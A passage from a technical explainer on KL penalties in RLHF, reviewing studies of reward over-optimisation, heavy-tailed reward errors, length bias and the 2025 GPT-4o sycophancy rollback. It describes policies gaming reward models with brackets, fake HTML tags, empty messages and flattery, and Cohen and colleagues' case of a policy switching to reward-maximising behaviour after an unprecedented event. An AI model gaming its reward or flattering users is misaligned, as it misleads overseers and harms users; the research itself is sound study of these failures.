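| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets beat a fixed reference model only at the smallest model size, and by half a point. When the team repeated the whole process for the 1.5B model with three seeds, resets beat the fixed reference model once and lost to it twice. Gradient regularisation beat the fixed reference model all three times, but did slightly worse than resets in the run with the most accurate reward model.

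Its largest gains came with a weak judge. The team trained policies on school mathematics and used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to score the answers. Without any penalty, a 0.5B policy learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, and training a 1.5B policy reduced its share of correct answers from 37.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Training with a KL penalty instead raised the share to 55.5 per cent, and training with gradient regularisation raised it to 67.8 per cent.

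## Does the penalty improve quality, or only stop training sooner?

Stiennon and colleagues, whose project produced the odd summaries full of "stubbornly" and triple question marks, also measured how quality changed with the strength of the penalty. Labellers compared human-written summaries with those from policies trained at several values of β.

Policies that had moved slightly away from the starting model wrote better summaries than it did. As policies moved further, the reward model kept predicting improvement, but labellers chose the policies' summaries less and less often. At the largest distances, summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people preferred less often. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, was a worse target than the reward model. When the team generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level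 than when they used a reward model to choose.

The curve shows that a moderate β gave better summaries than a very small one, but it doesn't show what the penalty contributed. The penalty may prevent collapse, so that a policy still writes usable text after long training. More modestly, it may make a run easier to stop at the right point, because a penalised policy stabilises on its own. A stronger claim is that it raises the best quality a policy can reach at any point in training. Stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment would also prevent collapse, so only an increase in best quality would be a benefit that good timing couldn't provide.

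### A gold reward in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the whole curve. This would have taken too many human judgements, so they used scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead, which they called the gold reward. They took 100,000 pairs of responses written by a policy and marked the one with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, or *proxies*, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on a proxy's score alone and tracked the gold reward.

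They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the starting model writes *n* responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Nothing trains the model, but the kept responses still follow a different distribution from ordinary samples, and its KL divergence has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 10.0 nats for 60,000. The other method was PPO, with no KL penalty in the main experiments.

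The team plotted gold reward against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes in the policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so *d* behaves more like an ordinary distance. If a policy moves from an even choice between two responses to 60 and 40 per cent, the divergence is 0.020 nats. Moving twice as far, to 70 and 30 per cent, raises the divergence about fourfold, to 0.082 nats, but only about doubles *d*, from 0.14 to 0.29.

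### Where quality peaks

With the starting policy's gold reward set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d)$$

Each α and β is a constant fitted to the data, and these βs are unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast quality rises at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it.

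A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak lies at *d* = α/2β and has a height of α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln *d* − β, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\,\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

Dividing each curve by its own peak removes the constants. If *x* is the distance as a multiple of the distance at the peak, best-of-n follows 2*x* − *x*² and reinforcement learning follows *x*(1 − ln *x*). The formulas therefore imply the same cost of missing the peak for every proxy:

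| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gold reward | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| Eight times | −234% | −11% |

A negative share means the responses are worse than the starting model's. In reinforcement learning the peak is fairly broad, so stopping at half or twice the KL divergence of the peak loses less than a tenth of the gain. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

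Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data that stopped at 1,000 responses, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at *d* = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training.

Larger proxies had a smaller fitted β, so gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

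Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to policies leaving the kind of text on which the proxy was accurate, which is the problem the KL penalty is supposed to limit. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score one point above average on the proxy are then, on average, half a point above average on the gold reward. The gold reward would therefore keep rising with the proxy score, at half the rate.

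### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues then tested the penalty itself at several strengths, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At the same KL divergence, penalised and unpenalised policies earned the same gold reward, so the penalty did not improve quality. It only made the policy settle sooner, an effect they call "akin to early stopping".

This is close to what we would expect from the earlier emoji calculation, where stopping the idealised run at the right update gave the same policy as adding a penalty.

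Unlike in the calculation, penalised policies in the real runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones at the same KL divergence. Their gold reward was no higher, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have wrongly thought that the penalty helped.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Penalising the KL divergence amounts to maximising the same score within a limited region around the reference model, and a wrong score is still wrong inside that region. The penalty limits the damage from that error, but "it does not repair the proxy itself" (the score).

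Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They also note that PPO already discourages large changes between successive policies, which slows the drift from the starting model. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Because they compared PPO with both restraints to PPO with only the indirect one, the penalty might matter more in an algorithm that has no other restraint.

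### What happens when nobody stops the run

Even if early stopping and a penalty give equal results, a run with neither can end very badly. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger language model compare their summaries with human-written ones. The SFT model won 25.6 per cent of these comparisons.

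They used an ordinary reward model and a *pessimistic* one, which they had retrained to give lower scores to responses it might be overrating. During the retraining, the SFT model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the program picked the one that the reward model scored highest. The reward model then learned to minimise

$$\big(\text{average score of picked responses} - \text{average score of reference responses}\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{loss on the human comparisons}$$

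where λ is a fixed weight. The first part pushes down whatever the reward model currently likes best. The second part resists the push wherever the human comparisons support a high score, so the responses that lose most are those whose high scores have little support in the data.

The team then ran PPO against each reward model, with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL with penalty | Win rate without penalty | KL without penalty |
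|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, the policy trained with the penalty was well above the SFT model in quality, but the one trained without it was far below. This is strong evidence that the penalty prevents collapse. We can infer little about the best reachable quality, because the table doesn't include the unpenalised policy's quality before it had drifted 192.6 nats.

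With the pessimistic reward model, the unpenalised policy moved 114 nats from the reference model and still did slightly better than the best penalised one. A large KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself, but it is dangerous when the reward model misjudges text that far from the reference model. With a better reward model, the penalty lowered performance by 4.8 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues conclude that policy training needs no KL penalty if the reward model is pessimistic enough. But their method still relies on the SFT model at an earlier stage, when the reward model is retrained, for both the candidate responses and the baseline. In their other test, on film reviews, the unpenalised policy reached 98.3 per cent positive sentiment, against 91.8 per cent for PPO with a penalty. Like the reward that led GPT-2 to write "easily easily easily!", that score measures only sentiment,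 so it doesn't show whether the reviews were well written.

### Wrong answers in perfect form

The true reward in the Reddit task is a matter of opinion, but a program can check every answer to a number puzzle, which allows a cleaner comparison. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, trained a small GPT-2 model to combine three or four numbers into a target. For example, with 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 24, one correct solution is 4+6=10, 10−2=8, 8×3=24. The true reward was 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for valid arithmetic that missed the target and 0 for anything else.

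After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 43.5 per cent of new puzzles of the types it had practised. When PPO then trained it on the true reward without a KL penalty, accuracy kept rising throughout training. When PPO instead used a reward model trained on the same true rewards, also without the penalty, accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level.

The failures were well-formed wrong answers, not degenerate text. Asked to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 6, one policy wrote 6×3=18, 7−3=4, 18+4=22. The format and arithmetic are correct, but the result isn't 24. The reward model still gave it 3.3 points. Later in training, the policy often settled on wrong answers like this.

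Zhang and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not solve the problem, because it was either so strong that the policy stopped learning or so weak that performance fell anyway. They don't report accuracy for each β, so a value between the ones they tried may have been useful. Their substitute checks whether each token is among the reference model's most probable choices, which together make up 95 per cent of the probability. If any token falls outside this set, the whole response gets a score of −40. The policy can otherwise move freely, because the score does not depend on how much more probable it has made a response.

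Their published settings for training on the reward model include this rule, so the decline after 2,500 steps probably happened despite it. In a run with neither the rule nor a KL penalty, accuracy quickly dropped to zero. Like the KL penalty in other experiments, the rule seems to have slowed the damage without preventing it. Any rule about improbable tokens will have difficulty excluding wrong sums made of ordinary digits.

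### DPO, SimPO and the entropy bonus

One of the best-known methods for training on human comparisons without a reward model also uses no reference model. Its success suggests that an entropy bonus might replace the KL penalty.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the earlier formula that expresses the reward as β times the best penalised policy's log-ratio, plus β ln *Z*. It treats the policy in training as if it were already the best policy for some reward, and reads that reward from its log-ratios. Two responses to the same prompt share the same *Z*, so it cancels when they are compared. Writing ℓ for the log-ratio, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

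$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell(y_{\text{chosen}}) - \ell(y_{\text{rejected}})\,]\big)$$

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the policy's probability of the chosen response and halved its probability of the rejected one. The log-ratios differ by ln 4, or 1.39, so the loss is −log σ(0.139) = 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start. Training uses only the recorded pairs, so the policy generates no text.

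*Simple preference optimisation* (SimPO) drops the reference model. It scores a response by its average log probability per token, multiplied by β, and asks the chosen response to win by a fixed margin γ:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{chosen}}|}\ln \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{rejected}}|}\ln \pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, argue that SimPO is related to the entropy bonus in the same way that DPO is related to the KL penalty. The best policy with an entropy bonus of strength α is proportional to *e*^(*r*/α), so its reward is α ln π plus a term that again cancels in a comparison. Setting α to β/|*y*| and adding the margin gives SimPO. The cancellation is exact only for responses of equal length, since α otherwise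 differs between the two, so the link is looser than the one for DPO.

They then tried the entropy bonus in actual reinforcement learning, with a reward model and responses sampled from the policy. The task was again to summarize Reddit posts, and a language model judged the summaries against human-written ones.

With a 1-billion-parameter policy and the learning rate that suits KL-penalised training, every strength of entropy bonus led to over-optimisation. At a tenth of that rate, the runs that avoided over-optimisation won 50 to 55 per cent of comparisons, against 30 to 35 per cent for the SFT model. A run at the same lower rate with no bonus won about 50 per cent, so slower training explains most of the gain. This fits the early-stopping account, since a policy that takes smaller steps has moved less far when training ends.

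The results for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy fit the early-stopping explanation less well. No run with an entropy bonus beat the SFT model, even at a twentieth of the usual learning rate, while training with a KL penalty worked well at the full rate for the same number of steps. Tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 didn't help either. Çağatan and Akgün report one win rate per run, so an earlier checkpoint might have beaten the SFT model. Even so, slowing training down did not, by itself, reliably replace the reference model.

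In the runs that went wrong, entropy rose, so the policy received a larger bonus as its text got worse. Reversing the bonus to reward low entropy worked for the smaller policy, but the larger one either barely learned or over-optimised.

SimPO avoids this trouble because it learns from a fixed set of responses. No reward model scores the policy's new text, so the policy can't be rewarded for a string that such a model overrates. In DPO's loss, the reference model contributes the difference between its log probabilities for the two responses. Çağatan and Akgün also found that this difference, averaged over a batch, stayed within a narrow range during training. A constant margin could therefore have a similar effect. For methods of this kind, they conclude that reference models are "neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent overoptimization".

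### Comparing runs at their best

A fair test of whether the penalty raises the best quality a policy can reach has to stop every run at its best point. Ackermann and colleagues did this in their experiments on general instructions, using each run's win rate during training to decide when to stop it. Policies trained with the penalty still finished 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 percentage points ahead of unpenalised ones at the three model sizes. The penalty should have made no difference if it were only a form of early stopping. The smallest unpenalised policy finished level with the SFT model, at 12.8 per cent.

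This is the best evidence in these studies that the penalty can do more than stop training sooner. The published comparison has one run for each size, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain. But training with the penalty did better at all three sizes, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

The results may differ from those of Gao and colleagues because of the algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update for each batch of responses. PPO's clipping has no effect in that case, because the policy hasn't yet moved away from the one that generated the batch. Their unpenalised runs therefore had nothing to limit how far the policy moved, whereas Gao's still had clipping.

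In principle, a penalty could also work better than stopping at the right time. Stopping a run halts every change, including useful ones still under way. A penalty acts on each response separately, so it can hold back an exploit on one prompt while the policy continues to improve on another. This makes no difference in the idealised calculation, where the probability of each response changes at a rate set only by its score. But a neural network learns some things much faster than others, so it could matter in practice.

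In the same team's experiments with reference resets, longer rounds gave more gold reward at the same KL divergence from the original model, which also suggests that KL divergence alone does not determine quality.

When the reward is accurate, the penalty has less to offer. In their school mathematics experiments, Ackermann and colleagues also tried fixed rules in place of the weak judge:

| Reward | Policy size | Correct answers, no penalty | Correct answers, KL penalty |
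|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Weak judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Weak judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With fixed rules, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by about eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. It helped only under the weak judge. The team had not tuned β for this task, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm under the fixed rules.

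Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, show that preventing decline can conflict with getting the best result. They repeated Gao's experiment with open models, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation took a β of 0.2, which also prevented much of the possible gain. A β of 0.01 gave the highest final gold reward, even though some over-optimisation remained.

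Training five reward models from different random seeds worked better. One version used the lowest of the five scores, and another used their average minus a multiple of their variance. If the five models score a normal answer 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and a strange one 8, 1, 0, 2 and −1, both answers average 2. But the lowest scores are 1 and −1, and subtracting half the variance leaves 1.8 for the normal answer and −3 for the strange one. Both versions still over-optimised somewhat without a KL penalty. Adding one with a β of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, eliminated over-optimisation with no visible loss of performance. Coste and colleagues thus found that a light penalty can supplement a better reward, a use that neither Gao's early-stopping account nor Xu's pessimistic reward model suggests.

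### Choosing the stopping point

Without a penalty, the KL divergence in Gao's runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, *d*, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If quality peaks at step 1,000, then on the fitted curve the policy has 61 per cent of its best gain at step 2,000 and is back at its starting quality by about step 2,700. Somebody has to detect the peak without relying on the proxy score, which is still rising when quality starts to fall.

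A penalised run levels off, so an extra thousand steps do little harm. But the developer has to choose β, and can't tell the right value from the proxy score either. Trying five values takes five training runs. A single unpenalised run with regularly saved checkpoints passes through the whole curve, and people can compare those checkpoints afterwards. Early stopping may well take less compute to find the peak.

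The penalty is not always dependable as an automatic stop. Çağatan and Akgün found that small changes in the penalty's weight, β, could turn a good run into an over-optimised one, and that each model needed its own value even on the same data. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of long training runs on mathematics but gave lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the wording of the prompts. *ARMOR* describes training with a β of 1 as stable only because the policy could hardly change, which also kept it from improving.

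A developer might instead find the KL divergence at which a small policy's quality peaks, then stop training a larger one at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues' results give this approach some support, since quality peaked at nearly the same divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters when the proxy reward model stayed the same size. But in Çağatan and Akgün's runs with an entropy bonus, the 1-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter policies ended at almost identical divergences, and only the larger one had collapsed. A divergence that is safe for one policy and reward model may be too large for another, so the developer still has to check the responses.

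## What can still go wrong when the policy stays close?

The KL divergence doesn't measure how good or bad a policy's responses are. A policy can stay within a fraction of a nat of the reference model and still get nearly all of its average score from a few bad responses.

Suppose that ordinary responses score about 0, and the reward model mistakenly gives one meaningless string a score of 1,000. The reference model writes that string once in a billion responses. A policy that writes it 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves exactly as before, has a KL divergence of

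$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.161 - 0.010 = 0.151 \text{ nats}$$

The policy's average score rises by 10 points. The string has a large log-ratio, 16.1 nats, but this adds to the penalty only on the 1 per cent of responses that contain the string. At any β below 66, this policy has a higher penalised score than the reference model.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates a policy that starts from a bell-curve reference and moves 5 per cent of its probability to a new cluster six standard deviations away. This raised the usual reverse KL divergence by about 0.70 nats and the forward version by only 0.05. Here too, both grow in proportion to the share of probability moved, so a rare exploit adds little to either.

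### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this kind of exploit is possible. They write the learned score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the response's true quality and *X* is the reward model's error. What matters is the *tail* of each distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would allow:

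$$e^{tx}\, P(X > x) \to \infty \quad \text{as } x \to \infty, \text{ for every } t > 0$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

To see why this matters, extend the example so that a string with ten times the score is a thousand times rarer. That is a heavy tail. The policy can then get the same 10 points from ever rarer strings:

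| Score of the string | Reference probability | Share of the policy's responses | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 10 | 0.151 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 10 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 10 | 0.002 |

Each row multiplies the score by ten but adds only 6.9 nats to the improbability of the string, so a policy needs less and less KL divergence to reach a given average score through the exploit. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the scores of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches that score within that divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy's average true quality can end up no higher than the reference model's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being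 a good one when people make it a target.

When scores have light tails, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average score. For normally distributed scores, a policy can raise the average by at most √(2·KL) standard deviations, which is 0.55 at 0.151 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the best penalised policy grows without bound as β approaches zero.

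Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that a response's quality is unrelated to the reward model's error on it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems false in practice, and they use its failure to explain why Gao's experiments found quality falling even though reward models look light-tailed. In one of their examples, a little dependence is enough to keep higher scores from producing excellent responses. Quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors only on responses whose quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero and have light tails, but they vary more than quality does. Nearly all responses with extremely high scores therefore come from that middling range, even as the required score rises.

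The heavy-tailed theorem proves only that bad policies exist near the reference model, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence, or a controller that holds it at a target, as in the 2019 experiments on GPT-2. Once an exploit supplies most of the reward, a policy limited to a fixed amount of divergence gains more by making the exploit more severe than by keeping its other responses good.

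### What the reward models' tails looked like

Kwa and colleagues then measured the scores of two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. A model with a limited context can read only finitely many texts, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but in practice it matters whether they behave that way over the range a policy could reach.

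Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, an ordinary language model, were approximately normally distributed. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were too. The distribution of Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences was ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the team also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best string scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary text, and Llama gave it a log probability of −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 points. That is a very small gain for a divergence large enough to let a policy write only responses that score in the top one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary output.

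The gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues later found for a stronger reward model had a much bigger lead, scoring 26 points above GPT-5's answers. But at an improbability of 1,340 nats, it would gain only 0.02 points per nat, and a β of 0.05 would keep it rare. These measurements suggest that the exploit in the opening example is not a pressing danger for reward models like these. They don't rule it out, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed total score suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

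Capping the reward removes the problem. If no response can score above 10, writing the string 1 per cent of the time adds at most 0.1 points. But a cap can distort the goal when real outcomes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would no longer distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Changing the penalty is another option. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw recommends the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

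$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

In the opening example, the KL divergence is 0.151, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. Chi-squared divergence also limits how much the average error can change, in a way that KL divergence does not. If the error has a finite standard deviation under the reference model, its average can change by at most √χ² times that standard deviation. Laidlaw reports that penalizing chi-squared divergence outperformed existing penalties in five test environments, one of them RLHF.

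### A good predictor leaves bad behaviour cheap

A reference model can also be too permissive. Developers would ideally penalise the policy for departing from what people they trust would write, but they only have a model that predicts what people in general write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this difference matters more as the policy becomes more capable.

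Training a predictor makes the forward divergence small, so the model must give a reasonable probability to whatever people do. Training puts much less pressure on the model to rule out things people never do. Suppose a trusted teacher never ignores a student, but the model of that teacher assigns a probability of one in a thousand to ignoring a student. A policy that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite KL divergence from the teacher.

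A careful predictor assigns some probability to such behaviour, especially in situations it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised predictor, Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. Programs that predict badly then lose weight.

For any program that predicts trusted people well, a second program could make the same predictions until some unprecedented event, such as the first conversation of 2030, and predict reward-maximising behaviour from then on. If this takes 50 extra bits of code, the second program starts with 2⁻⁵⁰ of the first one's weight. That ratio stays the same until the event, because the two programs have made the same predictions about all the data so far.

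A policy can wait for the event and then behave as the second program predicts. The total penalty is at most about 50 × ln 2 ≈ 35 nats, however long the policy goes on. Each further action is more evidence for the second program, so the predictor soon assigns the new behaviour a high probability, and the penalty per action falls almost to zero.

More training data helps very little. It helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the simplest event still unprecedented takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

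They don't conclude that another measure of distance would do better than KL divergence in general. With total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, the only actions that become more probable are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. KL divergence at least stops the policy from taking actions that the reference would never take.

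### A teacher who learns to say nothing

No real language model is a Solomonoff predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student. The policy played a teacher, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. The reference model was also Mixtral, and each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

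A constant penalty per token proved hard to tune. Once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a stronger penalty prevented any learning. So the team built a network whose divergence over a whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit, which they set at either 10 or 20 nats. Ziegler and colleagues had aimed for a total of 10 nats in a single 24-token story continuation.

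With a limit of 20 nats of KL divergence, the policy, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns half a point, and empty replies are so short that many of them fit into one conversation. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, the reference model also gave empty messages a high probability, so continuing added very little. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy used nearly all of it on the switch to empty messages and was only partly successful.

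| Comparison, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reference model judged better | Trained policy judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat policy | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| 20-nat policy | 88.7% | 11.3% |

Making the conversations longer, with the same limit on total KL divergence, did not weaken the effect. Silence was about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low average KL per token can therefore be misleading, since a few large departures from the reference model at the start can change everything that follows.

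If the reference model shows a behaviour once in 22,000 conversations, a policy that shows it in every conversation can have a divergence of just 10 nats from that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than its measured divergence suggests.

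The experiment supports the claim that a policy can learn simple, unwanted behaviour while staying close to the reference model, but not the paper's other claim that behaviour earning nearly the maximum reward tends to be simple. Silence is simple, but not because it is optimal. The experiment also produced only a mildly rude teacher, which is much less serious than the loss of human control that motivates the theory.

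Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference model. Suppose three plausible hypotheses about the trusted people put the probability that they stay silent at 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and zero. An ordinary predictor would average these, but the pessimistic model takes the lowest, so it never chooses silence. Taking the lowest probability for every action can leave a total below 100 per cent, and the model uses the remainder to ask a person for help. If one of the hypotheses describes the trusted people correctly, a policy diverges from this reference model at least as much as it does from them. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model for language, and the researchers admit that it might often stop to ask and could hold back useful abilities.

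### Sentences and long-run aims

People who discuss AI safety often say informally that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. On this view, it keeps the text from turning into gibberish but does little to constrain the text's purpose, so a policy could write well-made paragraphs that lead to a bad conclusion.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job and trade shares full time, and the reference model opens with enthusiastic approval in one answer out of 50. A policy that always opens this way, and then continues as the reference model would, diverges from it by ln 50 = 3.9 nats over the whole answer. The 24 nonsense tokens in an earlier example added up to 166 nats. At a β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.2 points for the bad advice and 8.3 for the gibberish. If the reward model slightly overrates approval, the extra reward can easily outweigh the 0.2-point penalty.

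Still, the penalty does not overlook plans. Sorting responses into groups can never increase a KL divergence, so if a kind of answer makes up a share *q* of the reference model's responses and *p* of the policy's, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\ge\; p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This holds for any way of sorting, whether by wording, tone or intention. Changing the plan adds exactly 3.9 nats of KL divergence, all of which count toward the penalty. If the reference were the trusted people, a plan they would almost never follow would lead to a large penalty even if it were written in perfect prose.

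The penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference model, regardless of how harmful it is, so bad advice that one person in 50 might give incurs only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues point out that a learned reference model may also overestimate how often people would give such advice.

A small change in a model's output can matter more when the model acts over many steps, because one slightly unusual action can lead to very different results. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and co-workers showing that a penalty on actions can fail in such settings. Laidlaw and co-workers propose penalising changes in how often the system ends up in each situation, but Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails when it measures those changes.

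### Longer answers

Excessive length was the best-known failure of early RLHF in which the text stayed fluent. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found in three settings that most of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains in judged quality over the SFT model. The paper traced the bias mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the preference data.

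Extra length adds little KL divergence because most of the added text is typical of the reference model. Suppose that at the end of a paragraph, the reference model stops half the time and continues half the time. A policy that always continues for three more paragraphs adds several hundred tokens but only 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.1 nats of divergence, which at a β of 0.05 is a penalty of about a tenth of a reward point.

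Lambert notes that average users of Chatbot Arena prefer longer, complete answers, which they find more thorough and trustworthy. Length becomes a problem when answers score higher just for being longer. In 2024 a team reported that its 7-billion-parameter model had beaten GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat quality, but Lambert says the result did not hold up in real use. AlpacaEval and a similar test later added corrections for length.

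### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Lambert quotes a conversation in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

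The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in the company forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

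OpenAI's tests also failed to catch the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions. Many people enjoy sycophantic answers, and a check for degenerate text would have found nothing because such answers are grammatical and relevant.

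OpenAI has not said whether this training used a KL penalty or what the reference model was, so the case can't show that a penalty failed. It does show that when the balance between rewards shifts, a production model can go wrong while still writing readable prose. Agreement is common enough in human writing that a KL penalty would probably have done little to discourage it.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how several of the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors from late 2025. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

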